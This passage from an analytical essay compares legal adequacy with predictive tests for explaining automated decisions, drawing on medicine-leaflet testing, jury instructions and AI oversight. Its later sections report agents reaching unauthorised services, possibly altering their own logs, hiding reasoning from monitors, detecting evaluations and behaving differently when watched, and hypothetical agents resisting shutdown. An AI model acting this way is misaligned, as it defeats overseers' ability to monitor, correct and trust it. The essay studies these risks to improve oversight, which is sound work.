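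An explanation can also be legally adequate without helping people predict later decisions. For example, a public loan fund might have money for only one more loan and two equally qualified applicants, with published rules that require the official to draw lots. The official writes to the loser that both applicants qualified, that the fund could afford only one loan, and that the other applicant won the draw. These reasons are true and complete. The loser can contest them by asking for proof of the draw or by arguing that the two applications were not equal. But no letter, however detailed, could help the loser predict who will win the next draw.

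An explanation can therefore score low on prediction without being bad. In another dilemma used by Mayne and colleagues, five people would die either way. GPT-5.2's explanation was that its choice was arbitrary and made only because the task required one. Mayne and colleagues accept that their test cannot show whether this was true. To find out, an investigator would have to ask the same question repeatedly, sometimes with the genders swapped. If GPT-5.2 spared the same gender nearly every time, its choice was not arbitrary.

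### What an explanation is for

Selbst and Barocas think much of the debate confuses describing a model with justifying it. Some models are too complicated for anyone to follow, and a better description can fix that. Others are easy to describe but rest on patterns that make no sense to people. Selbst and Barocas quote the law professor Paul Ohm's prediction that marketers will one day use what fruit people eat for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them. A person could learn that rule and predict every advertisement without knowing why it works.

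Selbst and Barocas call the ability to predict a model "a remarkably flat and functional definition of understanding", but regard it as the minimum for any fuller understanding. Applying the law usually also requires evaluating the rule. Someone who knows all four conditions of the credit model can predict every decision but still can't tell whether five years in the job is a sensible requirement. People often rely on intuition to judge this, which works well enough for a missed payment but badly for breakfast fruit. Selbst and Barocas therefore recommend that developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. For the credit model, that might include default rates for people with three, four and five years in the job.

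Górski goes further and argues that justification should be the standard for consumers. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the argument they offer for it (the context of justification). A Polish judge may rely on an expert's opinion, but cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank should likewise not be able to justify a decision merely by citing a credit score. He calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because the bank formally complies while the customer learns nothing useful.

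Górski also suggests that language models could write these justifications from the details of the case and the output of technical explanation tools, with a set of logical rules to limit mistakes. This is the weakest part of his proposal, because a language model can write a persuasive argument for a decision whatever produced it. The answers about the self-driving car appear to be respectable justifications that did not determine the choice. The technical explanations would help only if they were accurate, and Górski says that they are not always faithful.

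His comparison with judges is also limited. Judges have biases and intuitions that never appear in their judgments, but an appeal court that rejects their stated reasons may overturn the judgment. For the comparison to hold, a bank would have to reopen a loan decision when its justification turned out to be wrong, rather than ask the software for another justification.

Zerilli is less demanding than either. He thinks it is often enough to explain a system the way people explain each other, in terms of beliefs and goals. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can usefully treat a complex system as a rational agent, without claiming that machines literally have beliefs. When a council bans tall buildings, for example, people want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as protecting the area's parks.

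Such an account must be brief enough to understand, and it must track the system's behaviour closely enough that people can predict its outputs much better than by chance. Zerilli says that these predictions should be at least as accurate as the ones people can make from a human decision-maker's reasons, though he concedes that it may be impossible to measure the accuracy of the latter. With such an account, someone with the right expertise can often judge whether a decision was justified. For example, if a tool for predicting reoffending treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, knowing that would be enough to challenge its score.

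Zerilli uses prediction only to check that the stated factors operated, and agrees that it is not enough on its own. By his standard, the credit model's full rule does well, but the principle of inaction fails because the models stopped following it when the genders changed.

Zerilli's disagreement with Selbst and Barocas is smaller than it seems, and is mainly about how often readers already know enough to evaluate the stated factor. Zerilli accepts that readers sometimes don't. He mentions a system that found pneumonia patients with asthma recovered better than others, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only about the correlation could have drawn a dangerous conclusion.

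Zerilli also assumes that the systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for the trained classifiers he wrote about, but it is less safe for language models that write their own explanations. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model with an incentive to misreport its reasons.

### The reasons actually applied

Despite these differences, both standards require the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the decision. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and American lenders must accurately describe the factors they considered. Experimenters have no such rule, but well-chosen test cases will expose a false reason. Górski's justifications would also need to meet this requirement, because a customer gains nothing by refuting a reason that played no part in the decision.

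An investigator can check for this by changing the input. Changing a factor the explanation gives as a reason should change the result, as raising A's income to 30,000 does. If the lender had blamed A's debts, reducing them to zero would have left the result unchanged, showing that the reason was false. The result should also stay the same when the investigator changes something the explanation implies did not matter, such as the genders in the car dilemma. They may sometimes have to change several things together, as with the applicant who had two unpaid bills.

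Even if an explanation must give the real reasons for a decision, those reasons can be bad. Sovrano and colleagues count an accurate account of a biased model as faithful. If a lender admitted that it gave men extra points, its explanation could pass both tests, since applicants could use it to predict the lender's decisions and to challenge them in a legal case, which the lender would probably lose.

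## Areas of law that test comprehension on people

A judge reviewing an official's reasons decides what an imagined, suitably informed reader would understand, whereas medicines regulators ask for evidence from real readers. For example, before a company can sell a medicine with a new active substance in the EU, it has to consult patients about the leaflet in the box and send the regulator the results.

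### Medicine leaflets in the EU

The duty comes from *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the EU's main law on medicines for people. Under Article 63(2), a leaflet must be clear and understandable, "enabling the users to act appropriately". Article 59(3) requires it to reflect the results of consultations with "target patient groups". The directive does not prescribe a method, but the European Commission described one possible method in a 2009 guideline, which Kosovo's medicines regulator, AKPPM, reproduces in *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025).

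The method uses face-to-face interviews of up to 45 minutes. The company recruits people who resemble the patients or can imagine needing the medicine, or their carers if someone else will give it to them. It leaves out doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and tries to include people who find written information difficult. Testing then has three stages:

1. The interviewer tries out the questions on three to six people.
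2. The company tests and rewrites the leaflet until it gets satisfactory results from a group of ten.
3. Ten more people test the same version, which makes 20 in total.

Each person takes part only once and answers 12 to 15 questions, such as what to do after missing a dose. They can consult the leaflet throughout. The interviewer asks the questions aloud, in a different order and in different words from the leaflet, so that people can't answer just by matching phrases. Participants have to find the information, explain it in their own words and describe what they would do.

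The leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find each piece of information and 90% of those can show that they understand it. Together, these thresholds give 81%, which the Commission translates into 16 of the 20 participants. Every question has to reach that number, though not necessarily with the same 16 people. A leaflet would fail if all 20 people understood the dose but only 12 understood a warning.

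Twenty people is a small sample. If only 70% of patients would understand a warning, at least 16 of the 20 people tested would get it right about 24% of the time. The test can also fail good leaflets. If 90% of patients would understand each of 15 items, and the results for each item were independent, nearly half of such leaflets would miss the target on at least one item. The Commission describes the test as a development tool, and it is more useful for finding passages to rewrite than for measuring how many patients will understand them.

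Testing a text on people can find problems that a reviewer misses. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* describes a user test of the summaries that the EU's medicines agency uses to explain its assessments of new medicines. A patient had already reviewed each summary for readability, but people in the test still had difficulty finding and understanding key messages. A version with new headings, shorter sentences and fewer technical words performed well.

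The Commission allows other methods if the company can justify them, and a company can sometimes rely on tests of a similar leaflet. The company normally needs to test the leaflet in only one language and translate the result carefully. HALMED's *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026) still refer companies in Croatia to the 2009 guideline. A new directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of its provisions will not apply until December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

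### Labels on American non-prescription medicines

People who buy medicine without a prescription may have nobody to explain the label. US law therefore requires wording that an ordinary person is likely to read and understand when buying and using the medicine, and federal regulations extend this to "individuals of low comprehension". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires a company to show this in a study, for example before a new medicine can be sold without a prescription. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives nonbinding recommendations for these studies.

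The FDA wants a broad sample that includes people with no interest in the medicine. The share of participants with low literacy should match the share among American adults, and the company should test reading ability directly, because years of schooling are a poor measure of it. The company also reports the results of low-literacy participants separately, because the overall average could be good even if weak readers misunderstand the label.

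Before the study, the company decides which messages matter most and sets a target for the share of people who must understand each one. The target depends on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. To allow for chance, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above the target. This rule is much stricter than the EU example. With a target of 80%, everyone in a group of 20 would have to answer correctly. In a group of 400, 340 correct answers would be enough.

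Many of the questions describe an imaginary person. In one of the FDA's examples, Jennifer's son is eight years old and weighs 52 pounds, and the participant works out how many teaspoons the boy should take. In another, John has diabetes and wants to take the medicine. The participant says whether that is okay and explains why, because a guess would be right half the time.

The FDA warns that comprehension data "do not predict consumer behavior" and uses other studies to find out what people will do at home. Its *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) covers tests of whether people can apply a label to their own health and correctly decide whether the medicine suits them. A person could answer the question about John correctly and still forget that their own condition is on the list of warnings. In an actual use study, participants use the medicine.

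### A jury that asked for help

American courts take a different approach to jury instructions, even when a misunderstanding could lead to an execution. In 1993 a Virginia jury convicted Lonnie Weeks of murdering a state trooper and then had to choose between a death sentence and life imprisonment. The law allowed a death sentence only if the prosecution proved at least one of two aggravating circumstances, that Weeks would remain dangerous or that the killing was outrageously vile. Even then, the jurors could choose life imprisonment.

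After several hours, the jurors sent the judge a note asking whether they had a duty to impose death if they found one of the circumstances, or whether they still had to decide between the sentences. Weeks's lawyer asked the judge to say plainly that a life sentence was still possible. The judge instead told them to reread a paragraph of their written instructions. It said that if they found one of the circumstances, they "may" choose death, or that they "shall" choose imprisonment if they believed from all the evidence that death was not justified. More than two hours later, the jury sentenced Weeks to death.

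In *Weeks v. Angelone* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence 5–4. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that courts presume a jury understands a judge's answer to its question. Without that presumption, he said, courts would have to reverse a decision every time a jury asked about a constitutional matter, whatever the judge replied.

Rehnquist also cited what he called empirical factors. Each juror had confirmed in court a verdict stating that the jury had considered the evidence in Weeks's favour. The jurors had deliberated for two more hours, which would have been unlikely if they thought the law left them no choice. They had asked questions before and could have asked another. Weeks's lawyer had told them in his closing argument that they could still choose a life sentence. Weeks had to show a reasonable likelihood that the jury had misunderstood, and the majority saw only a slight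 possibility.

Justice Stevens, writing for the dissenters, thought the note rebutted the presumption. The jurors already had the paragraph when they asked what the rule was, so he saw no reason to think reading it again had helped. He pointed out they might have spent the two hours arguing about what it meant. They might also have considered the evidence in Weeks's favour only when deciding whether he would remain dangerous, without realizing it could justify a life sentence even if they found the killing vile. Stevens thought a 50–50 chance of misunderstanding was more than enough to overturn a death sentence.

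Both sides were guessing from indirect signs. Nobody had asked the jurors whether they could choose a life sentence after finding an aggravating circumstance, and American courts generally don't let jurors testify about their deliberations. The correct answer under the law is yes, so researchers can ask other people the same question, vary the judge's reply, and count how many get it right.

Garvey, Johnson and Marcus tested the presumption on mock jurors in *Correcting Deadly Confusion* (2000). Their results counted against it, and they argued that judges should clear up such confusion directly. A mock jury can't establish what Weeks's own jurors believed, and its members know that nobody's life depends on their verdict. But the presumption is a general claim about how people understand judges' answers, so evidence about other people is relevant.

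### Why the law tests only some texts

Leaflets are probably tested partly because many people read the same text, so one test can protect all of them. A planning inspector writes reasons for one case, and few people need to act on them. But the number of readers can't be the whole explanation, because some jury instructions are reused too. The instruction in Weeks's case used standard Virginia wording that the Supreme Court had already considered in another case two years earlier. Virginia could have tested that wording on ordinary people, just as drug companies test leaflets.

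| | Medicine leaflet | Standard jury instruction | Reasons for one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do many people use the same text? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| When does the law examine its clarity? | Before sale | Usually on appeal | After a challenge |
| What happens if it is unclear? | The company rewrites it | The court may order a new hearing | The official may have to decide again |
| Can a tester define the right answers? | Yes | Often | Only in part |

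Timing probably matters more. A drug company needs permission to sell, so the regulator can refuse until the leaflet is good enough, and the company pays for the test. If readers misunderstand a draft, it is easy to correct before anyone takes the medicine. Nobody had to approve the jury instruction on the basis of such a test. The judge could still have easily cleared up any misunderstanding when the jurors sent their note, but correcting it on appeal would have meant sentencing Weeks again. Rehnquist's argument about constant reversals concerns that later burden, so it is a poor reason not to test standard wording before anyone uses it.

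Stevens thought the fear of constant reversals was greatly overstated, because a simple and direct answer would have avoided the error. His argument covers juries that ask questions, but a confused jury may never send a note. The leaflet standard would also be awkward to apply after a verdict. If each of twelve jurors independently had an 80% chance of understanding an instruction, all twelve would understand it only about 7% of the time. Discussion would probably correct some mistakes. Still, a regulator can approve a leaflet that four of 20 people misunderstood, but a defendant wants to know whether their own jury understood.

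A test also needs questions with correct answers. The correct dose for Jennifer's son is on the label, and the law determines whether a jury may choose a life sentence. For the planning permission in *Porter*, a tester could ask readers which of Linda Porter's circumstances the inspector relied on. But the tester could not mark their answers on whether those circumstances outweighed the protection of the land, because that was the matter in dispute. Review by judges is a better way than a questionnaire to decide whether the inspector dealt with that matter properly.

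### From understanding a text to predicting a system

The questions about Jennifer's son and John resemble those in a counterfactual simulation, since the reader has to apply a text to a new case. However, an answer is correct in a label study if it follows from the label, and in a simulatability test if it matches what the model does.

Someone who understood the lender's sentence to applicant A would pass a leaflet-style test on it, but could still wrongly expect the credit model to approve applicant B, whose debts are too high. People could also score just as well on a comprehension test of a false explanation, such as one that blamed A's debts.

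Clinical trials and the regulator's review provide separate evidence that a medicine's instructions are safe to follow, but somebody would have to run an AI system on new cases to check that its explanation leads to correct predictions.

A widely deployed AI system meets many of the conditions that make testing practical. If a lender sends thousands of applicants the same notice about how its model works, one test covers all of them. A language model that writes a new explanation each time is harder to test, because the tester can only judge a sample and assume the rest are similar. Either test can take place before release, when a failure means rewriting the explanation rather than reopening thousands of decisions.

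Running the system also provides the right answers, at least when the output is an approval or a refusal. The right answers are harder to establish for an agent that can complete a task in many acceptable ways, or for a model that gives different answers to the same question. Running the system cannot settle whether refusing A was fair.

The Commission normally expects a new consultation when a company makes significant changes to a leaflet. A lender, however, could change its model without changing its notice. People would understand the notice as well as before, but predictions based on it might now be wrong, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with leaflets. A change to the model would therefore have to trigger a new test as well.

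The main gap is that none of the duties to explain automated decisions described earlier requires a company to test its explanations on people. SCHUFA's new points-based credit score would be a good first case to test. A regulator could give several hundred people the table of points and an imaginary consumer's details, change one detail, and ask them for the new score. SCHUFA's own software could mark the answers.

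## Which test better serves oversight of capable AI systems

A refused borrower needs to understand one past decision, but an overseer also needs to anticipate what a system will do, because much of the purpose of oversight is to stop the system before it does damage. Legislators and courts have begun to describe what overseers should know and be able to do, but they say little about how to check whether overseers meet those requirements.

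### What the law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Like the Act's other main duties for these systems, Article 14 will not apply until December 2027.

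Some of the abilities that Article 14 covers depend on prediction. An overseer can notice that a system is behaving oddly only if they have some idea of how it normally behaves. Reversing an output, which Article 14 also covers, requires the separate skill of recognizing that the output is wrong. The article doesn't set a score that overseers have to reach for either skill, so a company could try to comply by writing a thorough manual without checking whether readers can predict the system or catch its mistakes.

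English administrative law requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This duty could serve some of the same purpose. Lord Diplock set it out in a 1976 House of Lords case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. The education minister ordered it to follow the plan. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, particularly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He had not established whether the council could manage without them, and the House of Lords ruled against him.

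Huq argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that this duty should cover AI recommendations. If a risk score materially influences a decision, the official should look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and do so more thoroughly the more they rely on the score. The duty would matter most where a human plays a meaningful part in the decision, because the UK's special safeguards for automated decisions don't apply there.

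The duty isn't very demanding, though. Officials choose which inquiries to make, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not just because further inquiries would have been sensible. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review when important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, since a decision may be irrational if the official lacks central information about the system. Even then, an official might satisfy a court by learning that the system is right 95% of the time, without knowing how to recognize when it is wrong.

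### The argument from prediction

An invented example helps here, because the credit model only answers yes or no. Suppose a company has an AI agent tidy its customer database overnight. The agent may merge duplicate records but must not delete any customer's only record. An employee watches it and can stop it. The case for judging the employee's explanations by prediction has three premises:

1. Overseers have to act before harm occurs, at least when the harm is hard to undo.
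2. To act in time, they have to predict what the system will do if they leave it alone.
3. An explanation helps them only so far as it improves those predictions.

If all three are true, predictive understanding is the right standard for explanations given to overseers.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or human review. The time to respond can be short. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that had found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company ended the run two and a half hours after that. A reviewer in such a case knows what the agent has done and has to judge what it will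 do next.

The second premise also applies when overseers follow a rule, such as stopping any agent that opens the file of backup passwords. The employee following the rule doesn't have to make a prediction, but whoever wrote it had to predict that an agent opening that file was likely to cause trouble.

The third premise is weaker. In two of the apartment experiments, people who could see a simple formula predicted the model best but corrected its error about an odd apartment less. A defender can reply that these people already had the prediction they needed and failed to notice that the predicted price was absurd. If so, overseers may still need predictions, but good predictions are not enough. An explanation could make the database agent easier to predict while drawing attention away from the one deletion that matters. The test would therefore have to record both what people expect and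 whether they intervene at the right moments.

There is also a problem with how experimenters usually score predictions. Stopping the agent costs something, so the employee should stop it only if the expected harm is greater than that cost:

stop if p × H > C, or equivalently if p > C ÷ H

The employee should stop the agent when pH > C, where p is the probability that the agent will do the harm, H is the cost of the harm and C is the cost of stopping. If a deletion costs £5,000 to put right and a stop costs £50 in lost work, the employee should stop the agent whenever the probability of a deletion exceeds 1%.

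Suppose an explanation correctly raises the employee's estimate of the chance of deletion from 0.5% to 3%, which should change what the employee does. In a forward simulation with a yes/no question, the employee would still answer "no deletion" after reading it, so the simulatability gain would be zero. An explanation that raised the estimate from 40% to 60% would change the answer but not the right course of action, because the employee should have stopped the agent anyway. Evaluators should therefore ask overseers for probabilities and look closely at the low ones.

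Running the credit model is plainly better than trying to predict it, since a run takes a moment and the answer is always right. Trial runs are less dependable for agents. The employee can give the agent a copy of the database and watch what it does, but the agent may leave the copy intact and then delete records from the real database, perhaps because another program changed them in the meantime. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describes agents as non-deterministic and able to choose their own strategies, which makes them harder to predict, verify or contain. The employee therefore still has to predict what the agent will do, with the trial run as evidence.

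The objection does show that explanations should be compared with trial runs. If someone can spend an hour either reading an explanation carefully or doing 50 trial runs, the explanation has to help more than the trial runs do. The experiments with people compared explanations with no explanations, which is a much easier test to pass.

### The argument from accountability

Others would start from what happens after something goes wrong. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, divide the oversight of AI into auditing a model before its release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The argument from prediction mostly concerns the first two. Investigation supports a different argument:

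1. Oversight requires somebody who answers for what the system does.
2. Outsiders can't hold that person to account without a record they can understand and challenge.
3. Legal adequacy is the standard for checking whether the reasons in such a record are good enough.

On this view, legal adequacy is the better test. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) similarly argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not make systems more capable if doing so makes them harder for people to scrutinize.

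Suppose the database agent deletes the records of 4,000 customers. The customers and the regulator will want to know who gave the agent permission to delete records, what warnings the company had and why nobody acted on them. An employee who predicted the deletion exactly but said nothing would get full marks in a simulatability test. The company also has to decide which risks it may take with other people's data, and it can't settle that by predicting what the agent will do.

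The main objection is to the last premise, because a fluent system can give acceptable reasons that did not determine its output. In the self-driving car dilemma, two language models gave respectable principles but abandoned them when the genders changed. If the company asks the agent why it deleted the records, the agent may give a clear, relevant answer that suitably cites company policy but is false.

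A lawyer could reply that the legal standard already requires the real reasons, and that courts can check them by ordering a party to produce internal records. Judge McMahon did this to find out how officials had chosen which grants to cancel. The reply has some merit, since Rein finds that AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning.

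But an agent with enough access might alter the log of its own actions, whereas an official usually can't alter every copy of an email sent years ago. Rein therefore recommends treating an agent's reasoning and other output as untrusted, and protecting the software that records them as carefully as any critical security system. Even an unaltered record of the agent's reasoning can mislead. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

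The lawyer's reply works best for records the agent did not write and can't change, such as the database's own list of deletions. These show what happened and when, but often not why. To find out why, an investigator would have to change the agent's instructions or data and run it again. Legal adequacy rightly requires that the reasons be real, but a court needs experiments to find out whether a model's reasons are.

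Testing legal adequacy also usually depends on someone bringing a challenge. A borrower who is refused a loan gets a letter and can complain about it. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, there is no decision letter, and the victim may not know for weeks. The law on giving reasons developed around decisions that officials knew they were making, and much of what an agent does doesn't resemble those decisions.

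### The case for testing or simplifying the system instead

People can pass a prediction test and still miss the system's errors, and a false reason can satisfy a reader. Instead of judging explanations, a company could test the system directly and measure how often it fails, or use a system simple enough not to need a separate explanation.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, make the case for simpler systems. Their target is software like LIME and SHAP, which produces an explanation of a complex model's output after the fact. They find three faults in it:

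- **The explanations are not unique.** Several different ones may fit the same output, as with applicant A's refusal, so they are a poor guide to what to do next.
- **They are not sincere.** The software may not identify the factors that actually led to the output. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design".
- **They come afterwards.** People usually need to know someone's motives before they blame or praise them, and an account constructed later can't supply those.

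Babic and Cohen prefer what they call interpretable models, such as shallow decision trees and formulas that add up a few factors. The invented credit model is an example. They accept that in some fields, including parts of medicine, the most accurate models can't take this form, so legally requiring interpretable models could make predictions worse. They would rather lawmakers choose between interpretability and accuracy than assume that an explanation added later will make the choice unnecessary.

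This is good advice for credit scoring, where SCHUFA has moved to a points table. It helps little with the database agent, because nobody knows how to turn a large language model into a shallow decision tree. Even when people can see a model's workings, they may not be able to follow them, as the participants who struggled with small models on paper found. A company can still put simple limits around a complex agent. For example, the database could reject every deletion unless a person approves it, and the employee can understand that rule completely without understanding the agent.

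For complex systems, that leaves direct testing. It measures what people care about, whether the system does harm, but testers have to think of the conditions in advance. Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. By a standard rule of thumb, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in a thousand. If people then use the system a million times, it could still fail up to about a thousand times. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. If none of the test databases contained two customers with the same name and date of birth, the 3,000 successes are no evidence of how the agent will handle such a pair.

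Supporters of testing can reply that every method fails under conditions nobody foresaw. An overseer can't predict how the agent will treat the two customers either, if nobody has thought that such customers might exist. But a good explanation can suggest which conditions to test. Heatmaps showed people that the husky classifier relied on the background, so they could foresee trouble with a husky on grass before testing any such picture. Likewise, if an explanation of the database agent shows that it matches people by name and date of birth, an overseer can see the need to test it on two people who share both.

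Explanations can also help after an unexpected result. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, describes how auditors at Anthropic investigated a model that sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. A tool that describes the model's internal activity in words helped them trace the replies to badly formed training data. Tests would have shown how often this happened, but not what to fix.

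### How the arguments fare with current systems

The three arguments are harder to compare because AI systems keep improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organization METR that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

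In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated earlier horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for a system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. An overseer who knows only the horizon therefore can't conclude that it is safe to leave the model unsupervised for 27 hours, or predict better than chance whether it will succeed at such a task.

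An overseer can't realistically predict every action in a long task. If a task has 200 steps and the overseer has a 99% chance of predicting each one, independently of the others, the chance of predicting all 200 is only about 13%. Most of the errors would be harmless, such as expecting the agent to merge records in a different order. The argument from prediction still holds if the overseer only has to predict the few things that matter, such as whether the agent will delete a record, exceed its permissions or report a failed task as finished.

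The length of these tasks also weakens the argument from accountability. A person can't read everything an agent does in the equivalent of three or four working days, so companies have other models read it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and the reasoning the other writes down while planning them. The overseer then reads the monitor's summary of the agent's account. If the monitor gives a fluent but false reason for clearing the agent, the overseer has the same problem as with a false explanation from the agent itself.

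Monitors also have less and less to read. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is models' need to write down their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Technology), summarizes a test in which models solved mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

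AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the result doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use. But written reasoning helped simulators more than the other kinds of explanation Hong and Roth compared, and it is part of the record that investigators rely on. If models do more of their thinking silently, the arguments from prediction and accountability both lose some of their best evidence.

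A different difficulty with direct testing is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. However, Ifeng Technology reports that AISI found that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

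Some models can apparently sometimes tell tests from real work. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an article about Anthropic's tool for describing internal activity, a Claude model registered that it was in an evaluation on 26% of problems from a standard coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months. In *Evaluation Awareness*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns that a model could appear cooperative in testing and then gather passwords or resist shutdown once deployed. IAPS adds that developers used two recent models to help debug the software for evaluating them, which gives a badly behaved model a chance to interfere with its own test.

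A simulatability test built from staged cases has the same weakness as a safety test, since the overseer learns to predict how the model behaves when it may have detected that it is being tested. Courts reviewing real decisions avoid this problem, as do experimenters who take their cases from records of ordinary use.

Cost is another obstacle. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, to see how long they take, would use 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the pace of development and the price of computing are putting pressure on evaluators. Not every safety test needs a human comparison, but somebody has to decide whether the system did well, which is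 hardest for work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers may have to examine the model's internal activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that does this. One copy of the model turns activations into a short text, and another is trained to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, on the theory that this requires the text to contain the same information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed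 cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward the text for being faithful or easy to interpret. In principle, a text could help the second copy rebuild the activations and still mislead a person. They found that the texts became more informative during training. But in the CHIVE experiments, the same kind of tool did not help a strong reader predict which edits would change a model's odd behaviour.

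*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a similarly mixed picture from Anthropic's interpretability team. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now underlie monitors that the company runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has shifted from trying to explain its models completely to safety work that should produce results within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a comparable change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Babic and Cohen's preferred solution, a system that people can understand from its own workings, is therefore not available for the most capable models and may not be for some time.

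The prediction test suits an overseer better than legal adequacy does, because legal adequacy is a standard for reasons already given, and an overseer may have only minutes to act. This holds only if the test uses real cases and measures whether people intervene. Legal adequacy suits people the system has harmed, and nothing in the experiments on prediction would replace it for them.

### A proposal for combining the tests

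Under this proposal, a company would have to show three things before counting human oversight as a safeguard: that its overseers can stop harm in time, that the explanations they rely on give real reasons, and that people affected by a decision can challenge it. The proposal does not describe existing law or established practice, and its numbers are illustrative.

| What the company has to show | Who or what the testers examine | Cases | Threshold |
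|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers stop harm in time | 20 working overseers with the explanation and 20 without it | Records of real work, cut off before the critical moment | All 20 with the explanation stop each serious kind of harm, and 16 of 20 stop each lesser kind |
| The stated reasons are real | The system | Repeated runs with one factor changed | The result changes, or stays the same, as the explanation implies in 90% of cases |
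| People can contest a decision | 20 people like those affected | Decisions with a mistake planted in the data | 16 of 20 find the mistake and see why it matters |

The overseers should be the people who will do the job, not the system's developers, and they should have completed their usual training. Testers would assign them at random to the two groups and show both groups the same logs and output, so that any difference in results comes from the explanation. Each overseer would read a partial record of the agent's work, estimate the probability that it is about to break a particular limit, and decide whether to stop it. Half the records would come from runs that went wrong. Some of those runs should involve failures of a kind the training did not cover, since an overseer who recognizes only familiar failures adds little to an automatic alarm.

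Real failures may be too rare to provide enough test cases, especially with a new system. The testers would then have to stage some, and should report those results separately in case signs of a test changed the model's behavior. They could also slip a few old records into an ordinary night's work, because people who know that half the cases are bad will be more watchful than an employee who has seen nothing go wrong for a month.

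Setting a separate threshold for each kind of harm prevents a good average score from hiding a failure. The threshold of 16 out of 20, which comes from the EU's leaflet tests, is too lenient for serious harm, because 16 successes are quite compatible with a true success rate of 60%. Even if all 20 people succeed, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 83%, so a company that wants to show a higher rate would need to test more people.

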